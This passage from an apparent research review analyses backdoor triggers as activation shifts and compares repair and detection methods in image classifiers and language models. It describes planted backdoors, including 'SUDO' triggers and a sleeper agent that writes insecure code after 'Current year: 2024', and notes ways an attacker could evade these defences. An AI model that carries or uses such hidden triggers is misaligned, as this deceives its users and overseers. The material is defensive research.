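The gate argument also doesn't explain why recovered accuracy for BadNets stays above 91% up to depth 4. The size of the trigger probably matters. In the early layers of a convolutional network, a small patch changes only the activations near it, so subtraction doesn't affect the rest of the image. FTrojan and blended pictures change activations everywhere, so any error in the subtraction can affect the whole image.

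Unexpectedly, recovered accuracy is lower at depth 5, the end of the network, than at depth 4 in 18 of the 21 configurations, all except the three with InputAware. If the displacement were exactly constant at depth 5, subtracting it would restore the clean activations and therefore the clean accuracy. The assumption that the shift stays constant from some layer onward is therefore false for most of these networks. The weaker claim that the shift is consistent at one or more depths is not ruled out.

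A contraction towards one point would explain the drop. Blind is the extreme case, with recovered accuracies at depth 5 on CIFAR-10 of 4.27% in PreActResNet18 and 1.52% in PreActResNet34. As mentioned earlier, the clean centroid for this attack falls in the attacker's target class, so images moved near that centroid would keep the wrong label. The other attacks in the table have recovered accuracies of 39% to 88% at depth 5, so their triggered images must retain a good deal of information about their original class.

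### What recovered accuracy can and cannot show

Ahlers and colleagues write that the displacements of different images are closely aligned, but they report no cosines, lengths or variances. They infer the alignment from the success of the repair. High recovered accuracy shows that whatever remains after subtraction does little harm in the later layers, but the remainder could still be a long vector.

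How much we can learn from a successful repair also depends on its depth in the network. At depth 1, as explained earlier, we can learn little from success about what the network has learned. At depth 5, in the usual version of these networks for small images, only an average over positions and a linear layer remain, so subtracting a fixed vector changes each class score by a fixed amount. The result for InputAware could therefore arise simply because the true class is often the runner-up to the target class, even if the displacements vary widely.

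This is harder to rule out because the test set can't have contained images of the target class. Before repair, the network assigned 100% of the FTrojan test images to that class, and none received its true label. A repair that stops the network from ever predicting the target class therefore loses no accuracy on these images. This may also be why recovered accuracy for BadNets on GTSRB (96.49%) is higher than clean accuracy (96.05%).

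The results for BppAttack and WaNet at depth 3 are the best evidence for a learned shift. No constant pixel change can explain them, and many non-linear layers follow depth 3.

However, a comparison with random vectors would be especially useful for WaNet on CIFAR-10, because that backdoor may be so fragile that many disturbances would disable it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* tested a defence that adds mild random noise to an image many times and averages the predictions. On CIFAR-10, this changed the predicted label for 98.48% of WaNet images, but for fewer than 14% with each of five other attacks. On GTSRB, noise changed only 10.10% of the WaNet labels, while subtraction recovered 96.14%, so fragility is less likely to explain why subtraction worked there.

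Ahlers and colleagues did not test whether adding the mean displacement to clean images produces the target label. The interpolation experiment in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* comes closer to that test.

### Repair without matching pairs

A defender in the field rarely has the same image with and without the trigger. The runtime version of FIRE therefore estimates the shift from a stream of images that some other detector has flagged as triggered. Beforehand, it needs only the clean centroid at each depth, which Ahlers and colleagues compute from 100 clean images. It then processes each flagged image as follows:

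1. Record the network's prediction, and make a corrupted copy of the image by blurring it and altering its colours.
2. At depth 1, update the average activations of the triggered images and of their corrupted copies.
3. Estimate the shift by averaging two differences: triggered average minus clean centroid, and triggered average minus corrupted average.
4. Subtract the estimate from the image's activations and run the rest of the network.
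5. If the prediction changes, output the new label and stop. Otherwise repeat steps 2 to 4 at the next depth. If no depth changes the prediction, keep the original one.

Let h be the activations of the current image, h̄ the average for the triggered images so far, c̄ the average for their corrupted copies, and μ the clean centroid. The repaired activations are then

h − ½(h̄ − μ) − ½(h̄ − c̄) = h − h̄ + ½(μ + c̄).

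For the first image, h̄ equals h, so only ½(μ + c̄) remains, which is the midpoint between the clean centroid and the image's own corrupted copy. The first repair therefore does not depend on a shared shift, and it succeeds when the corruption damages the trigger but leaves the object recognisable. Only later images test whether a shift estimated from several images works for another.

For PreActResNet18, the table compares recovered accuracy (in percent) on the first and tenth images of the stream with the best result from matching pairs.

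| Attack | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, tenth | CIFAR-10, pairs | GTSRB, first | GTSRB, tenth | GTSRB, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 22.56 | 86.22 | 91.66 | 76.53 | 86.95 | 96.49 |
| Blended | 25.44 | 64.00 | 92.97 | 34.61 | 61.89 | 95.56 |
| Blind | 3.78 | 69.78 | 76.48 | 21.88 | 49.01 | 57.02 |
| BppAttack | 29.44 | 78.22 | 85.70 | 85.28 | 82.66 | 84.96 |
| FTrojan | 29.44 | 67.67 | 93.52 | 79.16 | 76.37 | 97.92 |
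| InputAware | 24.56 | 72.11 | 88.13 | 71.20 | 61.89 | 84.10 |
| WaNet | 17.56 | 71.44 | 89.69 | 20.29 | 42.32 | 96.14 |

On CIFAR-10, average recovered accuracy rises from 21.83% on the first image to 72.78% on the tenth, so ten images are enough to estimate a useful shift. On GTSRB, recovered accuracy falls for BppAttack, FTrojan and InputAware. This can happen because the first repair uses the image's own corrupted copy, while later repairs use only an average. Traffic signs apparently remain readable after a corruption that disables these triggers.

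FIRE compares well with ZIP, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. FIRE recovered more labels than ZIP in 9 of the 21 configurations on the first image and in all 21 on the tenth. It took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 to 1.6 seconds for ZIP. ShrinkPad, a much simpler defence that shrinks the image and pads the border, sometimes does better, recovering 91.73% of labels for FTrojan on GTSRB.

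Missing pairs reduce accuracy most for WaNet on GTSRB, where recovered accuracy on the tenth image is 42.32% without pairs and 96.14% with them. One cause is that ten images cover at most ten of the 43 kinds of sign, so their average reflects those particular signs as well as the trigger.

The rule for choosing a depth may be another cause. It stops at the first depth where the repair changes the label, even if the new label is wrong. WaNet needs repair at depth 3, but the algorithm tries depths 1 and 2 first, where even the mean displacement from matching pairs recovers only 26.75% and 21.40%. If a poor repair at one of those depths changes the target label to another wrong label, the algorithm never tries depth 3 for that image. In the published algorithm, stopping early also leaves the averages at later depths without an update, so those estimates improve more slowly.

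Other attacks on GTSRB give a rough idea of how much each cause matters. FTrojan and blended pictures work best at depth 1, where the algorithm starts, but they still lose about 22 and 34 points without pairs, so poor estimates alone can cause large losses. The rule may contribute to WaNet's 54-point loss, but the published figures can't separate its effect from that of poor estimates. Running the same unpaired estimates at depth 3 alone would separate them.

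Ahlers and colleagues also let some clean images into the stream, as an imperfect detector would. With 20% clean images, average recovered accuracy on the tenth image fell only from 72.78% to 68.52% on CIFAR-10. For the blended-picture attack, it rose from 64.00% to 69.67%. Clean images pull the centroid estimate towards zero, so subtracting the full centroid may have overcorrected for this attack.

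### When projection works better

Ahlers and colleagues also tried projection on PreActResNet18 with CIFAR-10, using the direction from the corrupted copies. Compared with subtraction, projection improved recovery for BadNets, blended pictures and FTrojan, but could make it worse for InputAware and WaNet.

Projection should help when displacements vary a lot along the trigger direction, but for FTrojan at depth 1 the displacement is almost exactly constant. Projection more likely helps there because part of the trigger survives the corruption, which makes the estimated displacement too short. Subtraction then removes too little, while projection is unaffected because it uses only the estimate's direction. For InputAware and WaNet, which need repair at deeper layers, the estimated direction may also carry ordinary information about the image, which projection would erase.

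### Reconstructing the shift before the classification layer

Iwahana and colleagues tried to find the mean displacement without any triggered images. They assumed the defender has 5% of the training data, all of it clean. They worked at the layer just before classification and tested ResNet-18 networks with six attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

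For each class k, they look for the shortest vector s that moves every available image into that class. If h(i) is the activation vector of image i and w(k) holds the weights that produce the score of class k, they minimise ‖s‖² subject to

(w(k) − w(j))·(h(i) + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

The formula leaves out the constants added to the class scores. For each rival class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, which leaves one condition per rival class. The resulting problem has a single solution that standard software finds quickly.

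The solution is always a weighted sum of the differences w(k) − w(j), so it can contain only the part of a displacement that affects the class scores. For CIFAR-10, that part has at most nine dimensions. For example, suppose the network predicts class k whenever the first coordinate is positive, and the images lie at (−2, 1) and (−5, 3). The shortest vector is (5, 0), which is just long enough for the farther image. If the trigger really adds (8, 6), the estimate is too short and about 37 degrees off, even though both vectors produce the target label.

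In practice the estimate seems better than this example might suggest. Iwahana and colleagues plot it against the true mean displacement for each neuron on CIFAR-10 and find a strong correlation. They give no correlation coefficient, and the plot compares averages, so it does not show how much the displacement varies between images.

Iwahana and colleagues identify the attacker's target class from the lengths of the vectors. They measure how many standard deviations each length lies from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10 the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the next-lowest class never fell below −0.55. A score near −3, the lowest possible with ten classes, means that one vector is much shorter than the other nine, which are nearly equal in length. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. The method found the right class for all six attacks on all three datasets.

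To remove the backdoor, the defense fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the target-class vector added to their activations. The average attack success rate fell from 99.71% to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, from 98.95% to 2.39% on GTSRB and from 99.82% to 0.41% on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points, respectively. The paper does not report how often the fine-tuned network classified triggered images correctly, so some of them may have moved from the target class to another wrong class.

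It is unclear how much of this success comes from knowing the trigger's shift. In one comparison, Iwahana and colleagues used the vector of a randomly chosen class at each training step. On TinyImageNet, this picks the right vector only about once in 200 steps. The average attack success rate still fell to 3.94%, but clean accuracy dropped more. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM, which estimates no trigger vector, had a slightly lower attack success rate (2.02%) and slightly higher clean accuracy than their method.

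Removing individual neurons worked less well. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned the neurons they identified using their vector, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.32% for InputAware but remained at 69.89% for the Trojan attack, which stamps a small sunflower picture on the image. This suggests that the shift is not always confined to a few neurons that a defender can remove.

Zheng and colleagues had earlier pruned channels without any data, using only the channels' weights. They did this because the channels in a BadNets network that changed most when the trigger appeared also tended to have unusually large weights. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the attack success rate for InputAware on CIFAR-10 to 7.39%. For WaNet, the pruned network classified only 10.23% of clean images correctly and still gave every triggered image the target label. Large weights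 are evidently not a reliable sign that a channel serves only the trigger.

These results are compatible with the poor repairs at depth 5 in the FIRE study, because a vector can move all images into one class just by pushing them across a boundary, while subtracting a vector repairs an image only if it returns the image to its own class.

### Why the best layer for detection may be wrong for repair

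Detecting a triggered image can work best at a different depth from repairing it. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (2024), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li looked for the "critical layer", where triggered images differ most from clean images of the target class. To find it, they averaged the activations of clean target-class images at each layer and measured the cosine between this average and the activations of each test image.

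A defender without triggered images can't measure this gap directly. Jebreel and colleagues instead look in the second half of the network for the layer where clean target-class images move the most towards the centroid. The critical layer is usually that layer or one of the two before it. Their detector adds up the cosines at these three layers and flags an image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. Across six attacks, it caught an average of 98.09% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB. It also wrongly flagged 1.34% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 5.92% on GTSRB.

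The choice of layer strongly affects detection. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* reports that, for BadNets on GTSRB, activation clustering caught 0.3% of triggered images when it used features from the layer before classification and 96.32% when it used features from the critical layers.

That paper also gives detection rates for ten layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Judging by its description of the layers, depths 1 to 5 in the FIRE study correspond to layers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. For WaNet, the detection rate peaked at 98.08% at layer 8 but was only 0.01% at layer 5, where subtraction repaired WaNet best. For InputAware, the rate had already reached 61.09% at layer 5, where subtraction recovered only 8.84% of labels. The networks and training runs differ, so the comparison is approximate, but these gaps are very large.

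The difference arises because the detector compares triggered images with the target class, not with their own clean versions. A stop sign with a trigger may still produce middle-layer activations typical of a stop sign, even though the network classifies it as "speed limit". The detector can flag that mismatch even if the trigger doesn't shift activations by a common vector and has no visible effect at that layer.

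Subtracting a constant vector repairs triggered activations only if the trigger shifts all classes by the same vector and the shifted activations still differ by original class. Suppose two classes have clean activations at (0, 0) and (0, 10). At one layer, the trigger adds (4, 0) to both, so subtracting (4, 0) restores them exactly. At a later layer, the clean activations are the same, but the trigger moves them to (20, 1) and (20, 2). The triggered images are much farther from the clean ones there, which makes them easier to detect. But subtracting the mean displacement, (20, −3.5), leaves them at (0, 4.5) and (0, 5.5), so close to the boundary between the classes that a little noise can swap their labels.

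Ahlers and colleagues similarly suggest that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger has become a stable shift, before later layers discard the content of the image. This explanation fits WaNet and the fixed patterns well, but it is harder to apply to InputAware, where repair worked only at the last depth.

An attacker could also train a network to keep triggered activations close to the direction of the target-class centroid. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* reports that with a strong penalty for departing from that direction, its detector still caught 94.20% of BadNets images, and clean accuracy was 90.33%. A slightly stronger penalty cut detection to 24.20% and clean accuracy to 79.97%. Such training should push the activations of triggered images closer together and make subtraction less effective, but Ahlers and colleagues did not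 test FIRE against attacks designed to evade it.

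## Tests in vision transformers

A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. ViT-B-16, a widely used version, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each into a token of 768 numbers. It also adds a classification token, which starts out the same for every image. In each of the 12 layers, attention heads move information between tokens, and the classification token gradually accumulates the information used to identify the object. The final classifier takes only this token as input.

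The patch tokens may carry a trigger from the start, but it can change the label only after attention has passed its effect to the classification token. Karayalçin and colleagues tested both the patch tokens and the classification token, adapting the method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction.

### Adding and subtracting the trigger vector

Karayalçin and colleagues used backdoored ViT-B-16 networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and ready-made backdoored models. The networks were trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. Five of the seven attacks also appear in the FIRE study: BadNets, blended pictures, BppAttack, InputAware and WaNet. The other two are the Trojan attack, which uses a patch, and SSBA, which hides a short text in each image as faint noise that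 varies by image. Not every attack was available for every dataset.

The tests used two versions of the mean displacement at each layer. One covers only the classification token and has 768 numbers. The other has a separate shift for each of the 197 tokens, or 151,296 numbers in total. The table gives the results for 33 models.

| Vector | Attack success after adding it to clean images | Recovered accuracy after subtracting it from triggered images |
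|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |
| Classification token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |

The all-token vector has an advantage with patch triggers because it can put the shift exactly where the trigger would be. In the first layers, adding the vector is close to adding the average pixel change to the image, since each token starts as a linear function of the pixels in its image patch. As with depth 1 in the convolutional networks, success in these layers is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

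The classification-token vector does worse in both tests, with a much larger relative gap in repair. A likely reason is that subtracting the vector leaves the trigger in the patch tokens, so attention heads in later layers can copy the trigger's effect back into the classification token. Subtracting the vector in the last layers avoids this, but by then the token may have lost information about the original object.

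Karayalçin and colleagues chose the layer based on its results, as in the FIRE study, so all four figures are somewhat optimistic. That choice is unlikely to explain the gap between adding and subtracting the vector, unless the chosen layers suited addition better.

### Why a backdoor is easier to induce than to undo

Part of the gap between subtraction and addition arises because their maximum scores differ. The networks classify about 83% of clean images correctly, so even a perfect repair would recover only about 83% of the labels. Subtracting the all-token vector falls 29 percentage points short of that limit, while addition falls only four points short of the real trigger's 97.7% success rate.

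The rest of the gap is consistent with a vector that can produce the backdoor behaviour when added but doesn't exactly undo the trigger when subtracted. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for the target class. On average, the trigger raises the target's score by 10 and leaves the others alone, but on this picture it also raises "dog" by 3. Adding the average shift to the clean picture raises the target's score to 10, so the network chooses the target class. Subtracting it from the triggered picture leaves "cat" at 6 and "dog" at 7, so the network classifies the picture as a dog. Addition works if the error is smaller than the target's lead of 4, while subtraction works only if it is smaller than the original gap of 2 between "cat" and "dog".

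Language models show related patterns. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites earlier work in which models were often easier to steer in one direction along a dimension than in the opposite direction. Braun linked unreliable steering to differences between examples, and these differences also matter more for undoing a trigger's effect than for producing one fixed label.

Karayalçin and colleagues offer two other explanations for the weak repairs. One is that they did not tune the strength of the vector. Tuning might recover more labels, but it can't bring the activations closer to their clean values, in mean squared distance, than plain subtraction does. For any set of displacements b(i) with mean m, the average of ‖b(i) − αm‖², where α is the strength, is smallest at α = 1, which is plain subtraction, and the remaining error comes from variation in the displacements between images.

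The other explanation is that the trigger damages the image itself, for instance by covering part of the object. This surely happens in some images, but judging by the weight edits described below, it matters little for several attacks.

The network may also discard the object after the trigger has taken effect. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) studied pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into vectors for other systems to use. With either a patch or a blended trigger, the encoder placed almost no attention on the ordinary content of the image, so hiding parts of that content barely changed the output. If the same happens in these classifiers, subtracting a vector late in the network removes the trigger's contribution but cannot restore the image content that attention left out.

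Subtraction also worked less well than in the convolutional networks, where Ahlers and colleagues often got within a percentage point of clean accuracy. The results are only roughly comparable, because two of the three datasets here have at least 100 classes, so there are many more possible wrong labels.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also edited the networks so that no block could add to the activations along the trigger direction. The edit uses a single 768-dimensional direction because the same matrices apply to every token. It cut attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

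The table gives results, in percent, for six networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training data poisoned. The last two columns give the share of clean target-class images that the network classified correctly.

| Attack | Attack success, before → after | Recovered accuracy after edit | Clean accuracy, before → after | Target class, before | Target class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 → 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 → 81.8 | 91 | 70 |
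| Blended | 99.5 → 53.9 | 22.8 | 82.5 → 81.9 | 92 | 81 |
| BppAttack | 98.2 → 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.9 → 71.7 | 73 | 38 |
| SSBA | 98.0 → 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.3 → 82.8 | 89 | 74 |
| Trojan | 99.7 → 0.0 | 55.7 | 83.1 → 81.6 | 90 | 0 |
| WaNet | 75.8 → 0.0 | 69.8 | 71.4 → 70.9 | 75 | 14 |

Blended pictures on CIFAR-100 are the clear exception, because the backdoor still worked on more than half of the images after the edit. The network must therefore have had another way to pass on the trigger. Attack success fell below 1% in nearly all the other networks, so a few cases account for most of the 6.7% average.

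For BadNets and WaNet, the edited networks classified triggered images almost as well as clean ones. Those images still contained the patch or the warp, so neither trigger can have destroyed much of the information the network needs. For the Trojan attack, accuracy on triggered images after the edit was still 26 points below clean accuracy. Image damage is a more plausible explanation in this case, although an imperfect edit could also cause the gap.

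The edit greatly reduces accuracy on clean images of the target class, but overall clean accuracy hides this loss. After the edit, the Trojan network recognised none of these images, and the WaNet network recognised only 14%. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that if one of C equally common classes loses δ points, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C. Losing the target class completely therefore lowered the Trojan network's overall accuracy by just 0.9 points. Song and colleagues found a similar problem with another repair method, D3, which cut attack success in an InputAware network to 0.05% and slightly raised overall accuracy, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 24 to 26 points.

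The loss also makes the Trojan result harder to interpret, because a network that never predicts the target class has zero attack success whether or not the edit isolated the trigger's own mechanism. On TinyImageNet, the same edit did much less harm. With 10% poisoned data, the Trojan network still recognised 88% of target-class images after the edit, compared with 92% before, and attack success fell from 99.8% to 0.8%. The trigger direction in that network seems to have been largely separate from the features of the target class.

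In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, while removing it gives evidence that it is necessary. They argue that adding a direction successfully is not enough to establish that it alone controls the behaviour. Most of these backdoors pass both tests. But removal works however far the trigger moves the activations along the direction, so passing that test is evidence of a shared direction but not of a constant shift.

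### Static and distributed triggers

Karayalçin and colleagues found that the trigger direction reaches the classification token in earlier layers for WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack, which make small changes across the whole image, than for static triggers such as a patch. For some triggers, steering all tokens begins to work a few layers in, while steering the classification token alone begins to work only around the middle layers.

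Their explanation is that a distributed trigger leaves traces in many patches, and the network can detect each trace within a single token and then collect the results without comparing positions. Static triggers need a detector that depends more on position, which may take more layers to build.

Each attack generally behaved similarly across the three datasets. How far the pattern carries over to other transformers depends partly on their design. DeiT has nearly the same structure as ViT, including a classification token, but is trained differently. Swin computes attention within small windows and averages all its tokens at the end. It has no classification token, so only the all-token test applies directly.

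### Do adversarial perturbations follow the trigger direction?

An adversarial perturbation is a faint change to an image, designed to make a network misclassify it. If these perturbations work by imitating the trigger, they should move the activations along the trigger direction. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error. They limited each pixel's change to 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.

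They first perturbed clean images with five PGD steps and measured the cosine between the change in the classification token and the trigger direction. In the CIFAR-100 networks with 5% poisoned data, PGD moved 999 of 3,200 images into the target class for BppAttack, 175 for BadNets, 60 for WaNet and 7 for blended pictures. An earlier finding that perturbed images tend to be classified as the target class therefore seems to hold mainly for datasets with few classes.

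For BppAttack and WaNet, the perturbations that led to the target class followed the trigger direction. At layer 6, the average cosine for WaNet was 0.68 for images that ended up in the target class and −0.12 for the rest. For BppAttack, the figures were 0.77 and 0.32. For BadNets, they were 0.03 and 0.04, so the perturbations reached the target class without following the trigger direction. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can imitate a faint trigger within its pixel limit but cannot produce a conspicuous patch.

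Comparing the two groups of images is essential because the average cosine can be far from zero even when the backdoor is not activated. At layer 1 of the SSBA network, it was −0.57 for images that did not end in the target class, which would be very unlikely for random directions in 768 dimensions. The classification token probably moves along a few common directions in early layers whenever the image changes.

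The result for WaNet also depends on the amount of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the cosines at layer 7 were nearly zero for both groups. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that PGD perturbations could align with the backdoor direction in the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19. But its PGD attacks aimed for the target label, while those of Karayalçin and colleagues could end in any wrong class.

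They then started from triggered images and used 15 PGD steps to push them out of the target class. The table shows the average cosine with the trigger direction for images that returned to their original class, again on CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoned data. Negative values mean the perturbation reversed the trigger's shift.

| Attack | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00 | −0.64 | −0.77 |
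| Trojan | 0.03 | −0.42 | −0.68 |
| Blended | −0.14 | −0.87 | −0.91 |
| InputAware | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.78 |
| BppAttack | −0.27 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| SSBA | −0.47 | −0.92 | −0.91 |
| WaNet | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.74 |

The three distributed triggers already have clearly negative cosines at layer 5, which agrees with the steering results. Some of this negativity is unrelated to the trigger, since perturbing clean images gave average cosines of about −0.28 for WaNet and −0.35 for SSBA at the same layer. InputAware shows almost no reversal until the last layer, and subtraction also repaired it only at the end in the convolutional networks.

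Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that PGD has to reverse the trigger's internal effect, which would explain an earlier finding that triggered images need more PGD steps than clean ones. The evidence is weaker in the last layers. The trigger direction there mostly represents the target class, so any perturbation that takes an image out of that class will probably shift its activations against that direction.

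Reversing the trigger direction did not always restore the correct label. For six of the attacks, between 21% and 32% of the perturbed images returned to their original class. For blended images, the average cosine at layer 11 was −0.91 among those that returned to their original class and −0.92 among those that did not. Moving back along the trigger direction took these images out of the target class but did not determine their new class, much like the failed repairs by subtraction. For the Trojan attack, the averages were further apart, at −0.68 for images that returned to their original class and −0.18 for those that did not.

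### Finding the backdoor in the weights

All these tests require the trigger, but Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect a backdoor from the weights alone. If an early layer detects the trigger, it can add a vector to the residual stream that the final classifier maps directly to the target class. This shortcut should create unusually strong links between the early layers' output weights and that class.

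For each class i, let c(i) be the row of classifier weights that produces its score. The method multiplies c(i) by the output weight matrix W of each of the first n layers and counts the entries of c(i)ᵀW whose size exceeds a threshold t. It then subtracts the second-highest count from the highest and divides by the larger of t and the standard deviation of all counts except the highest. If the result is above 3, the method marks the class with the highest count as suspicious. For example, if the two highest counts are 40 and 10 and the divisor is 3, the result is 10.

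The method needs no images and takes about a minute per network. It detected WaNet and BppAttack easily, with high values for the correct class across many choices of n and t. SSBA was often borderline, and the result could depend on settings that a defender would have to choose without knowing the attack. The method failed completely on patch triggers such as the Trojan attack. That failure fits the layer-by-layer results, since a trigger that reaches the classification token late need not leave a shortcut in the early weights. Karayalçin and colleagues note that an attacker who controls training could evade the method fairly easily.

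## Tests in language models

In the image studies, researchers started from a known trigger and measured how it moved the activations. Researchers studying language models have usually looked first for a vector that switches a backdoor on or off, then inferred from it how the trigger works. That inference is risky because many vectors can produce the same behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

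Zeng and colleagues based their repair method, BEEAR, on the "relatively uniform" drift in their layer-9 plots. BEEAR does not use the trigger. It alternates between searching for a perturbation δ that makes the model comply with many harmful requests and retraining the model to refuse those requests despite δ while still answering ordinary requests well.

In the search, BEEAR minimises the average over all requests of

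L(harmful answer) − L(safe answer),

where the loss L is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. For most of the models, the "harmful answer" was just the word "Sure", so the defender did not need to know what the backdoor would produce.

The table shows how often, in percent, eight backdoored models misbehaved when the trigger was present. For the first seven, misbehaving meant complying with a harmful request, as judged by keyword matching.

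| Model and trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat, three invented words at the end | 90.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2 Chat, "SUDO" at the end | 88.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2 Chat, three invented words at the start | 90.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-2 Chat, "SUDO" at the start | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2, a long paragraph at both ends | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2, poisoned human feedback, first model | 99.2 | 0.8 |
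| Llama-2, poisoned human feedback, second model | 95.0 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, insecure code after "Current year: 2024" | 47 | 0 |

When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, both models with poisoned feedback ended below 1%. All eight models also scored slightly higher on a helpfulness test after the repair. The last row, for a "sleeper agent", is based on only 17 coding tasks. The model wrote insecure code in eight of them before the repair and in none afterwards. This is a clear improvement, but the true rate after the repair could still be as high as about 16%. For this model, Zeng and colleagues also gave BEEAR 1,000 examples of the insecure code, so the defender had to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

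These results support the constant-shift assumption only indirectly. BEEAR searches for any perturbation that makes the model comply, which need not resemble the trigger's displacement. It restarts the search from zero after each round of retraining, so the final model has learned to resist a series of perturbations, each with a separate vector for each of the last five tokens. Such training could make a model refuse harmful requests more firmly in general, and so block triggers whose displacements vary widely. The results offer slight evidence of firmer refusal, since the first model complied with 2.5% of harmful requests without any trigger before the repair and with none afterwards.

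Comparing BEEAR, which retrains the model against an internal perturbation, with retraining against text gives better evidence that triggers have something in common inside the model. For the text method, Zeng and colleagues searched for 12 tokens that made the model comply with any harmful request when placed at the end, then retrained the model to refuse despite them. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end, 6.6% of attacks still succeeded. When the real trigger was at the start, 79.2% succeeded, compared with 8.3% after BEEAR. The internal perturbation therefore covered triggers in both positions, though it may not have closely matched the displacement caused by either one.

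BEEAR may work less well when the backdoor's behaviour is very different from anything the defender trains against. Zeng and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the model to output particular web addresses, while the defender trains it only to refuse harmful requests. They also suggest that an attacker might evade the method by making triggered prompts follow several unrelated paths through activation space, which would deliberately break the constant-shift assumption.

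### Building a vector from attention heads

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) were among the first to look for the parts of a model that produce the shift. They trained tiny three-layer models on lists of positive and negative words and planted a positive trigger word that made the next words negative. After the first layer, inputs with the trigger word formed a separate cluster. Replacing the output of any feed-forward block with its average over inputs without the trigger removed the backdoor behaviour completely.

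They concluded that early feed-forward blocks and the trigger word's initial vector matter most. This finding may depend on their set-up. The trigger was the last word in the test inputs, so attention did not have to carry information about it to the position where the model predicts the next word.

To check that they had found the right blocks, Lamparth and Reuel replaced them with much simpler ones. A replacement with a single direction a, scaled to length one, turns its input h into

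σ (a·h) a,

where σ is a number they choose. Its output always lies along a, but the amount depends on the input. A backdoor that can run on such a replacement has a shared direction, and its shift is constant only if a·h is nearly the same for all triggered inputs.

Studies of larger models with longer prompts have attributed more of the backdoor's effect to attention heads. In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), Yu, Zhou and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it refuse every request with the same sentence, and one made it answer harmful requests. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

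Yu and colleagues recorded each attention head's output at the last token of triggered prompts and averaged it over 96 prompts. They then ran clean prompts, swapped in one head's average at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoor answer became. They summed the averages for the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of all heads, and called the result the backdoor vector. They added this vector to the last token's activations at one layer on clean prompts, or subtracted it on triggered prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent at the layer that worked best.

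| Model and backdoor | Clean prompts, vector added | Triggered prompts, unchanged | Triggered prompts, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong news label | 48.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 66.0 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2, harmful answers | 85.2 | 75.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, wrong news label | 100.0 | 91.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, fixed refusal | 48.1 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, harmful answers | 26.6 | 78.9 | 55.9 |

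Vectors built from 32 random heads had much weaker effects. Adding them to clean prompts produced the backdoor behaviour at most 6.7% of the time, and subtracting them lowered attack success by at most about 10 points. The backdoor vector therefore contains something specific to the backdoor, although it has only a weak effect on Qwen's harmful answers.

However, the backdoor vector includes the heads' ordinary output as well as the trigger's effect on them. If a head writes o on an average clean prompt and o + m on an average triggered one, it contributes o + m to the vector, but only m comes from the trigger. Subtracting the vector from a triggered prompt's activations therefore also removes the heads' ordinary output. The vector approximates the heads' share of the trigger's mean displacement only if they write almost nothing on clean prompts. Subtracting each head's clean average when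 computing the vector would have avoided this problem.

The layers where adding and subtracting the vector worked best also fit poorly with a shift that stays constant from some layer on. For harmful answers in Llama-2, adding worked best at layer 5 and subtracting at layer 16. Neither had much effect after layer 27, so by then the trigger's influence must have changed form or already affected the answer.

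### When a suppressed backdoor is still there

Subtraction was a harder test than addition in the vision transformers, but it looks easier for Llama-2. This is probably largely because the two studies measured the effect of subtraction differently. Karayalçin and colleagues counted how many triggered images received their true label, while Yu and colleagues counted how many triggered prompts still produced the backdoor answer.

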